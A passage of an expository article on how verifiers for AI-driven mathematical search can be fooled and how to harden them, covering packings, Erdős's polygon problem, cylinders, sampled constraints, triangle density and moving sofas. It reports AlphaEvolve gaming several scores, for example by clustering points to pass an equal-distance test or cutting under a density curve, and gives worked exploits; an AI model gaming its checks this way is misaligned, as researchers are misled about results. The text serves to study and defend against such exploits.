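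The evolved programs often end up calling a numerical optimiser. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues tested what optimisers can do without a language model. They wrote the disc problem as a set of inequalities and gave it to two general solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. A typical run spent 5,000 seconds on local searches from random starting points and then 10,000 seconds on a global search.

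For 32 discs in a square, they improved AlphaEvolve's first result from 2.93794 to 2.93957. By the same formula as before, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could account for at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ of this increase, about one part in 86. For discs in a rectangle of perimeter 4, whose proportions the solver may choose, they raised the record from 2.638 to 2.63930 with 26 discs and from 2.687 to 2.69015 with 27. They report no new record for 26 discs in a square, but say they matched the best known solutions in almost all cases.

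Solvers of this kind usually satisfy constraints only to within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so Berthold and colleagues took two precautions. First, they built in a safety margin by treating each disc as larger by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁸ in the overlap constraints and 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the boundary constraints. A solution that met these stricter constraints closely enough would meet the true ones exactly.

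They then recovered the lost margin using arithmetic with many more digits than double precision. Keeping the centres fixed, they increased all the radii by the largest equal amount the constraints allowed. Then they enlarged each disc in turn, from smallest to largest, until it met its nearest obstacle. They left a final margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding. This takes more work than subtracting 10⁻⁸ from every radius, but it loses almost nothing.

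Evolutionary search can still be useful for larger packings. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten new records for between 101 and 114 discs, at a total cost of $28. The records appear in Packomania's public table, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, and according to the paper they were accepted after independent verification. Such checks matter more for larger packings because the most that a tolerance can add grows roughly in proportion to the number of discs. For 114 discs, the maximum is about 63ε, four times that for 26.

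### Overlap penalties for hexagons and cubes

The verifiers so far reject a packing when an overlap exceeds a limit. In another group of packing problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a penalty instead. The task was to fit n copies of a shape, such as a regular hexagon with side 1, into the smallest possible enlarged copy of the same shape. If s is the scale of the container, AlphaEvolve had to minimise

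s + the sum of the overlap areas of all pairs.

Georgiev and colleagues write that they chose the penalty so that copies could not overlap in any locally optimal arrangement, meaning one that no small change improves. Whether the formula achieves this depends on how the shapes meet.

When the corner of one square enters the edge of another symmetrically to a depth d, the overlap is a triangle with area d², which is far less than d when d is small. If pushing the corner in lets the container shrink by an amount proportional to d, a small overlap always improves the score.

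This can happen when packing five unit squares into the smallest possible square. The best container has side 2 + 1/√2, or about 2.707. Four squares sit in its corners, and the fifth lies in the middle, tilted by 45 degrees, each of its edges touching a corner of one of the others. If the container shrinks by h and the outer squares stay in its corners, each of the four inner corners enters the middle square to a depth of h/√2, so the total overlap area is 2h². The score changes by −h + 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/4. The container then has side 2.457, the total overlap area is 0.125, and the score is 2.582.

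No valid packing of five squares can score below 2.707. The lowest score under this formula must therefore belong to an arrangement with overlaps, and that arrangement is also a local optimum. So the formula as printed does not have the stated property for every shape and number of copies. Georgiev and colleagues call their penalty "big", but the formula gives the overlap area a weight of only 1. Their code may have used a larger weight or another function.

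A larger weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a weight of 100, the best value of h in the five-square example falls to 1/400, and the score is still 0.00125 better than that of the true optimum. Differences of this size matter because Berthold and colleagues improved on AlphaEvolve's result for 12 hexagons by only 0.00027.

Edges that lie flat against each other are safer. If two shapes touch along a length L, pushing them together by d creates an overlap of about Ld. Because this is linear in d, a large enough weight makes the penalty exceed any gain from reducing the scale. Cubes are worse than squares because a cube's corner that enters another cube's face symmetrically to a depth d creates an overlap volume of only about 0.87d³. Multiplying the weight by 100 makes the best-scoring depth 100 times smaller for corners entering edges in the plane, but only ten times smaller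 for corners entering faces in space.

A penalty based on depth avoids this difficulty. Define the depth of an overlap as the shortest distance by which one shape must move to separate the two, and let δ be the largest depth in an arrangement. Let ρ be the radius of the largest circle that fits inside one copy, which is about 0.866 for a hexagon with side 1. Shrinking each copy about its centre by a factor of 1 − δ/(2ρ) moves its boundary inwards by at least δ/2 in every direction, so the copies no longer overlap. Enlarging the whole arrangement until the copies have their original size gives an exact packing with scale

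s/(1 − δ/(2ρ)).

This is the polygon version of the repair for discs, and it also shows how large a penalty must be. If s* is the smallest possible scale for a valid packing, an arrangement with overlaps of depth δ has a scale at most s*δ/(2ρ) below s*. So if the penalty is λδ and λ is greater than s*/(2ρ), no overlapping arrangement can beat the best valid packing, whichever way the shapes meet. For 12 hexagons, any λ above 2.3 is enough.

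AlphaEvolve fitted 11 hexagons into a larger one with side 3.931 and 12 into one with side 3.942, improving on both earlier records. Johann Schellhorn then analysed and refined these packings, and pointed out that AlphaEvolve's final construction was not completely symmetric. Berthold and colleagues later reached 3.92451 for 11 hexagons and 3.94165 for 12. In their final step, they spread the centres apart just enough to remove every overlap, recomputed the size of the container, and added a relative margin of 10⁻¹⁴. Since these packings are smaller than AlphaEvolve's, they confirm its upper bounds even if its penalty allowed its own hexagons to overlap slightly.

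For 11 cubes, AlphaEvolve lowered the container's side length from 2.912096 to 2.894531. It matched the known results for 9, 10 and 12 cubes. Georgiev and colleagues expect that manual analysis could still improve the 11-cube packing slightly, as it did for the hexagons. The improvement of about 0.018 is large compared with rounding errors, but a search that penalizes overlap by volume could still favor overlaps deep enough to produce it. The record therefore depends on the published cubes not overlapping, which anyone can check from their coordinates.

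## Coinciding points, parallel cylinders and equalities checked up to a tolerance

Shrinking the discs slightly repairs a packing with tiny overlaps and barely changes its score. A tolerance does more harm when a problem requires an equality, such as two distances being equal, a point lying on a line, or two cylinders touching.

If the discs in a packing have a little space between them, small errors in their positions do not matter. An equality has no such margin, so a verifier that works in double precision would reject almost everything without a tolerance. With a tolerance, it accepts every arrangement whose error is small, including some that may be far from any valid construction.

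Degenerate configurations cause the worst cases. As points merge or lines become parallel, the error in an equality can shrink towards zero even though the limit is not a permitted construction. Some of these arrangements can pass at any positive tolerance, because a stricter tolerance only requires the points to be closer together.

### Erdős's polygon problem

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, though this distance could differ from vertex to vertex. Such polygons exist if only three others are required. *Unit Distances Between Vertices of a Convex Polygon* (1992) mentions a nine-sided example by Danzer and gives a 20-sided one in which the distance is 1 for every vertex.

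The polygon has to be convex, because otherwise the problem is easy. For most choices of direction, adding up every subset of four unit vectors gives 16 distinct points, each at distance 1 from four others.

In his blog post, Tao writes that the first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place, so the verifier treated their distances as equal.

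For example, cutting off each corner of an equilateral triangle with side 1 at a distance of 10⁻¹¹ from its tip gives a convex hexagon whose vertices form three pairs, with the points in each pair 10⁻¹¹ apart. From any vertex, the four vertices in the other two pairs lie at distances between 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1 − 10⁻¹¹. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore accepts the hexagon as a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, although the four distances are not equal.

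Setting the tolerance to zero does not help. Suppose one point is at (0, 0) and two others are at (1, 0) and (1, 10⁻⁸). The distances from the first point to the other two are 1 and, by Pythagoras, about 1 + 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The next number after 1 in double precision is about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the computer stores both distances as exactly 1.

In the triangle, a shift that is sideways as seen from one corner is not sideways as seen from the other, so the points in each pair have to be closer together. It is still possible to build a complete hexagon that passes. Let h be the double-precision number printed as 0.8660254037844387, which is very close to the height of the triangle, and take the vertices

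(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 10⁻²⁰), (0.5, h), (0.5 − 2⁻⁵⁴, h), (0, 10⁻²⁰).

These six points are distinct, even as stored by the computer, and form a strictly convex hexagon. But the computed distance between any two vertices from different pairs is exactly 1, so each vertex passes a strict test for four equal distances.

### The revised polygon score

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the test with a score that penalises short sides. The verifier first rescales the polygon so that its largest distance is 1, so a program gains nothing by moving some points far away. For each vertex, it sorts the distances to all the others and picks the four consecutive ones with the smallest total gap. If these are d₁, …, d₄ and their mean is d, the error of the vertex is the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d. The verifier then divides this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

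The formula as printed gives a perfect match an error of 1, because all the ratios equal 1. Subtracting 1 would make more sense, since a perfect match would then have error 0. With that change, the truncated triangle has an error of 5 × 10⁻¹², and dividing by the squared side, 10⁻²², gives 5 × 10¹⁰, a very poor score.

Dividing the error by the side, rather than by its square, would not be enough. Suppose four points lie close together on a slightly curved arc, with spacing s, and four more lie on a matching arc at distance 1, facing the other way. With suitable arcs, the eight points form a convex polygon and the largest error is about 2.25s², because the points within each cluster are separated mostly at right angles to the line between the clusters. Dividing by s leaves 2.25s, which a program can make as small as it likes by moving the points together, whereas dividing by s² leaves 2.25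 at any spacing. A regular polygon with 20 sides already scores lower, at 0.79, so a search for low scores would not favour the clusters.

Without the subtraction, the score would depend mostly on the length of the sides. The regular 20-sided polygon would have an error of 1.019, about 2% more than a true counterexample's error of 1. A 20-sided counterexample would beat the regular polygon only if its shortest side were at least 99% as long. The code may well have subtracted 1. In the printed description, a polygon's score is also the minimum of its vertices' scores. That is the worst vertex's score only if errors count as negative, so the description probably leaves out a minus sign too.

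With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, but none in which every vertex has four. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, and even weaker if the code followed the printed formula. Even with the subtraction, the penalty steers the search away from polygons with some very short sides. A true counterexample of that shape would score well once its distances matched almost perfectly, but the approximate versions that the search would have to pass through first would score badly.

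The question was still open in August 2026, when *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) included it in a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the others.

### Cylinders that touch

In 1968 J. E. Littlewood asked how many infinite cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to place seven axes so as to minimise the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs. This smoother score led to a faster and more successful search than counting the touching pairs. It also avoids having to decide during the search whether a pair really touches.

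For two axes that pass through points p and p′ in directions u and u′, both of length 1, the distance is

|(p − p′) · (u × u′)| / ‖u × u′‖.

The denominator is the sine of the angle between the axes. When the axes are nearly parallel, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero, so rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ in the cross product have a larger effect on the result. At an angle of 10⁻⁶ they change it by about one part in 10¹⁰, but at 10⁻¹⁵ they can change it by a tenth or more. A search can then try different angles until the computed distance happens to be 2.

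To prevent this, the verifier required all contacts to lie in a cube with side 100. This excludes most nearly parallel axes, because they usually come closest to each other very far away. Some remain possible, but geometry shows that no four cylinders can all be nearly parallel. Suppose four cylinders have all their contacts in the cube and no two of their axes differ in direction by more than a small angle θ, in radians. Every contact is within 87 units of the cube's centre. The axes cross a plane through the centre, roughly perpendicular to them, at four points with distances between about 2 and √(4 + (87θ)²). Among any four points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √2 times the smallest, so θ must be at least 2/87, or about 1.3 degrees. Two or three cylinders can still be nearly parallel, so their distances need a separate check.

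The cube also excludes some real contacts. Two axes at an angle of 0.001 radians can be 3 apart near the centre of the cube and exactly 2 apart about 2,200 units away. The cylinders touch there, because they are infinitely long, but the verifier rejects them. *Symmetry, topology and the maximum number of mutually pairwise touching infinite cylinders* (2016) finds one arrangement of seven equal cylinders, along with its mirror image, and argues that any other should approach a degenerate one with some cylinders nearly parallel. If so, the cube excludes little of value for seven cylinders.

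Excluding exactly parallel axes loses no solutions here. Kitamura, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mutually touching cylinders* that a set of mutually touching cylinders with two parallel axes has at most six members, even if the radii differ.

AlphaEvolve reduced the sum for seven cylinders to around 10⁻²³ in two hours, so each distance was within a few trillionths of 2. This does not prove that seven cylinders can all touch each other, but *Seven mutually touching infinite cylinders* (Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai, 2013) had already proved it. For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the sum below 0.003. This may be because eight cylinders have more equations to satisfy than free parameters. Once the position of the whole arrangement is fixed, n cylinders have 4n − 6 free parameters and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 equations. That gives 22 parameters and 21 equations for seven cylinders, but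 26 parameters and 28 equations for eight.

Kitamura and colleagues have since proved that eight equal cylinders cannot all touch one another. Yet a sum of 0.003 means that every distance is within 0.055 of 2, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.06 would have accepted AlphaEvolve's arrangement of eight. Because the answer is now known, the eight-cylinder problem can also be used to test the verifier, like the Tammes problem with 12 points.

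AlphaEvolve found nine cylinders with different radii that touch to within numerical error. Kitamura and colleagues prove that there can be at most ten, but whether ten is possible remains open. The cube is a greater concern in a search for ten, since nobody knows whether a solution would have all its contacts close together.

### Points that are nearly in a line

The happy ending problem, which Erdős and George Szekeres studied in 1935, asks how many points, no three on a line, guarantee a convex polygon with k corners. Mathematicians have proved that the answer is 2^(k−2) + 1 for k = 4, 5 and 6, and conjecture that this formula always holds. Finding 2^(k−2) + 1 such points with no convex k-gon for some larger k would disprove the conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues searched for counterexamples for k up to 8 and scored each candidate set by its number of convex k-gons, with zero as the goal.

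If the verifier allowed three points on a line, a program could reach zero by putting all the points on one line, which leaves no convex polygons to count. Points that are almost on a line can also lead to a wrong count. To decide whether a polygon is convex, a verifier typically uses the sign of a computed area to check whether each set of three corners turns left or right. If the true area is smaller than the rounding error, the sign may be wrong, and the verifier can miss a convex polygon.

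The verifier therefore gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three points formed a triangle with too small an area. This makes the count reliable, provided the smallest allowed area is well above the rounding error. For points in a unit square, the error in a computed area is around 10⁻¹⁶, so a limit of 10⁻¹² would be large enough. The verifier then computes every left or right turn correctly, and a score of zero would disprove the conjecture without further repair. The verifier can leave this margin because the condition that no three points lie on a line only rules out an equality. The polygon and cylinder problems need their equalities to hold, so a margin of this kind would reject every solution.

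The safeguard excludes valid sets that contain very thin triangles. If every counterexample for some k contains such triangles, the search cannot find any of them. Scaling up the set does not help, because the rounding errors grow too.

For each k, AlphaEvolve found 2^(k−2) points with no convex k-gon, which matches the known construction. With one more point, it found sets with exactly one convex k-gon, but never a set without one. For k up to 6, finding such a set would have revealed an exploit, because it has been proved that none exists. The conjecture that none exists for any k is on Adamczewski and Bloom's list of open problems, and is not among the five that GPT-6 Astra resolved.

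### Points that lie on lines

Another of the 67 problems is to find the maximum number of incidences between n points and m lines, where an incidence is a pair consisting of a point and a line through it. The Szemerédi–Trotter theorem shows that this maximum is n^(2/3)m^(2/3) + n + m, up to constant factors.

A tolerance would make this problem meaningless. If 100 points sit in a cluster smaller than the tolerance and 100 different lines pass through it, every point is within the tolerance of every line, so the verifier counts 10,000 incidences. The true maximum is at most 1,046, because two distinct points lie on only one common line.

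Georgiev and colleagues avoided the tolerance in their initial experiments by allowing only points with integer coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. After multiplying by the denominators, a program can test each incidence exactly with whole numbers, so it can distinguish points that are close together.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines chosen one after another to pass through as many grid points as possible. This already achieves the right order of magnitude, so restricting to integers does little harm if the aim is only to get close to the maximum.

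Restricting coordinates to integers matters more for the inverse problem, which asks for a description of all arrangements that come close to the maximum. Some arrangements of points and lines cannot have integer coordinates, even after being stretched or distorted. For example, a configuration of nine points and nine lines found by Micha Perles requires the square root of 5. Allowing fractions would not help, because multiplying all the coordinates by a common denominator turns them into integers. The known near-maximal constructions use grids in various number systems, some of which include irrational numbers, so the integer restriction can exclude the examples that the inverse problem asks about.

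The restriction also excludes vertical lines, which have no slope, but this loses no generality. Shifting each point sideways in proportion to its height gives the vertical lines a slope and preserves every incidence, and the shift can be chosen so that the coordinates remain integers and no other line becomes vertical.

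## Constraints and integrals checked only at sample points

A verifier can test every possible incidence between a finite set of points and lines. Many other problems impose a condition at infinitely many points, such as requiring a function to be non-negative everywhere or a moving object to stay inside a corridor at every moment. Code usually tests such a condition at finitely many sample points, and it often estimates integrals from sampled values too. A search for high scores therefore tends to find constructions that violate the condition between sample points or make the integral estimates inaccurate.

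### Violations that fit between grid points

Suppose a function must be non-negative for every x between 0 and 1, and a program returns

f(x) = (x − a)² − d².

This function is negative when x is within d of a, an interval of width 2d. If the verifier tests a grid with spacing h larger than 2d, the whole interval can lie between two grid points. For example, if h = 0.01, a = 0.505 and d = 0.0049, f is about 0.000001 at the nearest grid points, 0.50 and 0.51. The function therefore passes even with zero tolerance, although its lowest value is about −0.000024.

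Multiplying f by a million keeps the sign of every value but makes the lowest one −24, so the small size of this violation doesn't make it harmless. A finer grid doesn't help for long, since reducing d hides the interval again. The finer grid makes violations narrower and probably harder to find, but it excludes them only if something limits how sharply the function can bend.

If the second derivative of f is at most M, then between neighbouring grid points f can dip at most Mh²/8 below the straight line joining its values there. A verifier that requires f to be at least Mh²/8 at every grid point therefore accepts only functions that are non-negative on the whole interval. In the example M is 2, so the largest possible dip is 0.000025, barely more than the actual violation. M has to come from a proof, because an estimate from the same grid points would have the same weakness as the original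 test.

Random sample points do not solve the problem either. If f is negative on 1% of the interval, 1,000 random points all miss that part about once in 23,000 attempts. If a search-mode routine tested two million such candidates, about 86 would pass. Scoring the winners again with new random points would catch nearly all of these. But if the verifier draws the same random points every time, they form a fixed grid with irregular spacing.

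Checking only some points does not always risk accepting a false result. One of the 67 problems, a conjecture of Schmeisser, concerns polynomials with all their roots in the unit disc. A counterexample would be a polynomial and a point in the convex hull of its roots that is more than 1 away from every critical point. Georgiev and colleagues tested the midpoints of segments between pairs of roots, and the points that divide those segments in the ratio 2:1. All of these points lie in the hull, so the conjecture would be false if any of them were clearly more than 1 away from every critical point. If the verifier missed a better point elsewhere in the hull, the polynomial's score would only be too low.

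A verifier that checks only sample points can be exploited when the score depends on the worst point, because it may miss that point. For example, the score for Crouzeix's conjecture is a fraction whose denominator is the largest value of a polynomial over a region, so missing that value raises the score. AlphaEvolve never scored above the conjectured limit of 2, so there is no sign of an exploit. A problem about an uncertainty principle carries a similar risk because it requires finding the last sign change of a function.

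### Irregular functions and numerical integration

The autocorrelation problem that produced impossible scores in the first AlphaEvolve experiment comes from Barnard and Steinerberger. For a function f, it asks how large the ratio

min ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

can be, where the minimum is over all shifts t from 0 to 1. Barnard and Steinerberger's best example is essentially 1/√(1 − 4x²) between −1/2 and 1/2. They also reported that a numerical attack "appears to be difficult".

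A verifier that computes every integral correctly can still give a false score if it tests only the shifts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Let f be a comb-shaped function that equals 1 on 20 intervals of width 0.01, spaced 0.1 apart, and 0 elsewhere. The integral of f is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. At a shift of 1, ten of the intervals line up with others, so the overlap is 0.1 and the ratio is 2.5. The other tested shifts give higher ratios, so the verifier reports 2.5, about six times the proved limit of 0.411. The true score is 0, because no intervals overlap at a shift of 0.05. Narrower intervals would raise the false score further.

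In the actual experiment, the flaw was in the integration. A verifier might, for example, estimate the integral of |f| from one set of points and the overlap from another. A function with narrow peaks at the second set would then appear to have a large overlap and a small integral.

The set-up gave such errors many chances to appear. Georgiev and colleagues had not yet thought of search mode, so each call to the language model produced only one function. To get more out of each call, they also scored thousands of simple transformations of that function. They accepted any function that AlphaEvolve proposed.

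If they tried the problem again, they write, they would use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. For such functions the verifier does not have to estimate anything. Let f take the value aₖ on the k-th step, let h be the width of a step, and let Rⱼ be the sum of aₖaₖ₊ⱼ over all k. At a shift of jh the steps line up, and the overlap is hRⱼ. At a shift of (j + θ)h, with θ between 0 and 1, a fraction 1 − θ of each step meets the step j places along, and the remaining fraction θ meets the one after that. The overlap is then

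h[(1 − θ)Rⱼ + θRⱼ₊₁].

This expression is linear in θ, so between two neighbouring multiples of h the overlap is never less than the smaller of its values at the two ends. If 1 is a multiple of h, the verifier can find the exact minimum by testing the shifts 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1. For the comb, h = 0.01, so the verifier tests 101 shifts. These include 0.05, so the score is correctly 0.

Restricting the search to step functions excludes most functions, including Barnard and Steinerberger's example, although step functions can approximate it. But every step function is a legitimate candidate, so apart from rounding, its score is a lower bound on the best possible ratio.

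Georgiev and colleagues did not report a second attempt, but they used step functions successfully on similar problems. For the convolution inequality with the constant C, AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Another problem asks how closely the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can resemble a function that takes only one non-zero value. A perfect match would score 1, and the record was 0.88922. A quick experiment reached 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. (If f may take negative values, the choice of where to put the absolute value in the inequality also matters, which is a question of definition rather than sampling.)

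The function that scored 0.961 is so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues describe it as difficult to plot. An irregular shape is therefore not evidence of an exploit. However irregular a step function is, its convolution with itself is piecewise linear, so a verifier can compute the integrals and the maximum in this score from the values at the breakpoints.

### Letting the program choose the grid

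Tao's example of a program that safely chose its own grid involves the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform. The transform describes the function as a combination of waves. The program searches for a function f that maximizes ‖f̂‖_q / ‖f‖ₚ, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f, p is between 1 and 2, and q = p/(p − 1). The norm ‖f‖ₚ is the p-th root of the integral of |f|ᵖ.

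Georgiev and colleagues' verifier replaced f with a step function with 2J steps between −R₁ and R₁, setting the height of each step to the value of f at the step's left end. The transform of a step function has an explicit formula, so the verifier could integrate powers of the transform to high precision. In some runs AlphaEvolve could choose J, R₁ and another cut-off, R₂.

This is safer than sampling the two norms separately, because the verifier scores an actual step function whatever J and R₁ the program chooses. If R₂ limits the range over which the verifier integrates the transform, cutting off the rest can only lower the score. The integration still carries some risk, since the transform of a wide step function oscillates quickly. If a program made both R₁ and R₂ very large, the transform could have more oscillations than a fixed number of integration points can resolve.

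The experiment tested this arrangement only weakly. The best function is known to be a Gaussian (a bell curve), and AlphaEvolve proposed it at once or within two iterations, so the search had little time to find a flaw. The best constant is also known (about 0.953 for p = 1.5), so a serious exploit would have been obvious.

For the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, which also involves the derivative of f, Georgiev and colleagues joined the function's values with straight lines. Sampling the derivative instead would have been risky, because the score divides by a power of the derivative's size. A program could return a smooth staircase that is flat at every sample point and rises only in between, so its sampled derivative would be zero. With straight lines joining the values, each of those rises contributes to the derivative.

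A conservative score should still reward gradual progress. Bérczi warns that without a smooth score, program search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. A verifier that gives zero to every function with a large error bound provides no signal for improving those functions. Subtracting the error bound from the score avoids this, because a program can then raise its score either by improving the function or by choosing a grid that reduces the error.

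### Straight lines below the triangle-density curve

In the triangle-density problem, the program supplied the sample points itself. The edge density ρ of a graph is the fraction of pairs of vertices joined by an edge, and the triangle density is the fraction of triples of vertices that form a triangle. The problem asks for the minimum triangle density at each ρ in very large graphs. Razborov had already found the exact curve, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

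Each program returned 100 lists of numbers. The verifier turned each list into a description of a large graph and computed its two densities, which gave 100 points in the plane. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas under those lines.

The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards between corners, so a straight line between two corners passes below it. One corner is at edge density ρ = 1/2, where a graph with two equal groups of vertices and edges only between the groups has no triangles. Three equal groups give the next corner, with edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. At ρ = 0.6 the line between these corners has height 0.1333, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.1415, so no large graph has edge density 0.6 and triangle density 0.1333. Over the whole arc, the area under the true curve is 7/360, 5% more than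 the 1/54 under the line.

AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, which brought its area below the true minimum. The graphs were valid, but the verifier also treated the points on the lines between them as achievable, which would have been correct if the curve had bent the other way. AlphaEvolve had not been told that the numbers described graphs, and it could find this exploit just by optimizing the score.

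The repair uses two facts about graphs. The first is that deleting edges never creates triangles, so if a graph has edge density ρ and triangle density t, the minimum triangle density at any lower edge density is at most t. The second is that adding edges to raise the edge density by δ raises the triangle density by at most 3δ. In a graph with n vertices, this takes about δn²/2 new edges, each of which completes fewer than n triangles, and there are about n³/6 triples of vertices.

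From each point, the corrected verifier therefore draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right. At each ρ it takes the lowest of these lines as an upper bound. The true curve never rises above this bound, so the area under the bound can't be smaller than the true area, wherever the program puts its points.

With only the two corners, the new bound at ρ = 0.6 is 2/9, about 0.2222. This is much higher than the true minimum, and the program can lower it only by supplying better graphs, such as one with an edge density close to 0.6. If every graph is optimal and neighbouring edge densities differ by at most δ, the bound is at most 3δ too high. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

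### Sofas that pass through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest area of a connected flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Gerver found a shape with area 2.2195, and Baek recently proved that no larger one exists. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, a program proposed a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations, and the verifier then computed the largest sofa that could follow it. One way to do this is to start with a shape that fills the corridor and remove every point that leaves the corridor along the way.

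If the verifier checks only the listed positions, it keeps points of the sofa that leave the corridor between those positions. If a program lists only two positions, one before the corner and one after it, a strip of width 1 and any length fits at both, so the area has no limit. Longer lists reduce the effect, but a sofa may still cut through the inner corner between two positions. Tao calls this "clipping", the video-game term for objects passing through walls.

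To prevent it, the mathematicians counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stay inside the corridor at all times. One way to do this is to bound how far a point can travel in a single step. If its path has length at most δ, the point is always within δ/2 of its position at the start or end of the step. A point that is at least δ/2 from the walls at both times therefore can't leave the corridor in between. Suppose the sofa makes a quarter turn in 1,000 equal steps. A point 1.5 units from the centre of rotation then moves about 0.0024 per step, so a margin of 0.0012 is enough to cover the rotation. The margin must be larger if the sofa also moves sideways, or if the verifier counts a small cell around the point.

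For two-dimensional sofas, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of Gerver's area. It came within 1.5% of the best known area, 1.6449, for a sofa that can turn both left and right.

The three-dimensional version has a corridor with two turns, far apart and in perpendicular planes. One known design is the intersection of two copies of Gerver's sofa, each thickened into a solid and matched to one of the turns. The other trims a thickened Gerver sofa to fit inside a cylinder, so that it can twist by 90 degrees between the turns. Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volumes as 1.7391 and 1.7699, using a grid of 3.4 million points.

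For AlphaEvolve's own designs, they represented the sofa as a cloud of points and smoothed the path so that every step was very small. They then established which points stayed inside the corridor throughout, and used these to derive a lower bound on the number of grid cells that never left it. Standard software for intersecting solids was too slow, and its errors were hard to control over thousands of intersections.

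The resulting sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and they estimate its true volume at 1.84. Any solid of this volume has a surface area of at least 7.1, so the 0.03 difference corresponds to a surface layer only about 0.004 thick. Finer cells and smaller steps would probably recover much of that difference.

The proved lower bound exceeds the better of the two earlier estimates by 0.04. If the grid behind that estimate covered a few square units, its points were about 0.001 apart, and an error of 0.04 in the volume is unlikely. The new sofa is therefore very probably larger than both earlier ones, although nobody has shown that it is the largest possible.

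### Flat polynomials

Littlewood asked in 1966 about polynomials p whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and whose absolute value |p(z)| varies little on the unit circle (the complex numbers z with |z| = 1). For degree n, the average of |p(z)|² over the circle is n + 1, so the natural quantity to study is the ratio |p(z)|/√(n + 1). Georgiev and colleagues ran one search to maximize the smallest value of this ratio and another to minimize the largest. In both searches, the score is better than it should be if the sample points miss the worst point on the circle.

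A coarse sample can be misleading. The polynomial 1 + z + z² − z³ has absolute value exactly 2, which is √(n + 1) for n = 3, at the four points 1, i, −1 and −i. It therefore looks perfectly flat on this sample, but between these points on the unit circle its absolute value ranges from 0.48 to 1.33 times √(n + 1).

Georgiev and colleagues sampled the circle on a mesh that balanced accuracy against speed, then rechecked the polynomials on a finer mesh after the search. The results looked comparable to some earlier ones for degrees up to about 40 but became worse for larger degrees. This decline suggests that the search had trouble finding good polynomials rather than that it had found an easy exploit.

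The second check is useful because the search did not use the finer mesh, so a polynomial that exploited the first mesh would probably fail the second check. This no longer holds if someone keeps changing the search until its results pass the second check, because the finer mesh then becomes part of what the search optimises.

A worst-case bound is available here at almost no extra cost, because a polynomial of degree n cannot have very narrow peaks. If its largest absolute value on the circle is M, then at an angle φ from that peak it is still at least M cos(nφ/2), as long as φ is at most π/n. With K evenly spaced sample points, one of them lies within π/K of the peak. If K is larger than n and the largest sampled value is M_K, it follows that

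M ≤ M_K / cos(πn/2K).

With ten sample points per degree, the true maximum is at most 1.3% above the sampled one, and with 100 per degree the difference is at most 0.013%. For the smallest value m and the smallest sampled value m_K, a similar argument gives

m² ≥ m_K² − (πn/2K)²M².

Odlyzko's extensive calculations suggest that for large n the best possible ratios are about 0.64 for the minimum and 1.27 for the maximum. Near these values, sampling 100 points per degree would leave an uncertainty of about 0.0003 in the minimum and less than 0.0002 in the maximum. A verifier that used the two bounds as its scores could not be exploited between sample points, and 10,000 evaluations would be enough for a polynomial of degree 100.

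### Volumes from random samples

Such a bound is harder to obtain for some shapes. The Kakeya needle problem is to find the smallest area that a set of thin triangles or parallelograms, each pointing in a different direction, can cover when they overlap. In the plane, Georgiev and colleagues computed the area with a geometry library and checked it by dense or random sampling. This is a stronger check than running either method twice, because an exploit would have to work against both kinds of calculation.

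In three dimensions, they used dense random sampling to estimate the volume covered by n² slanted prisms. For n up to 64, AlphaEvolve found arrangements with lower estimated volumes than a construction based on Keich's. When n = 64, each prism is 1/64 (about 0.016) wide. For comparison, a million evenly spaced points in a unit cube are 0.01 apart. A search that minimises the sampled volume may favour arrangements whose thin parts avoid the sample points. The improvements may still be real, but small ones would need a new estimate with different points, and a proof would need an upper bound on the volume.

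### Sampling and proof in 2026

EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents work on open mathematical problems, publishes its verifiers so agents can run them locally. The verifier for a problem based on the prime number theorem draws ten million samples. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (2026) reports that the platform's organisers audit the verifiers by hand and update them when agents expose numerical or validity problems. Publishing a verifier lets outsiders find faults, but it also lets an agent test any number of candidates before submitting one.

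Georgiev and colleagues describe a version of this problem that shows what those samples can miss. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x for large x. Chebyshev had earlier proved weaker bounds using a finite list of weights v(n) for which the sum of v(n)/n is zero. If

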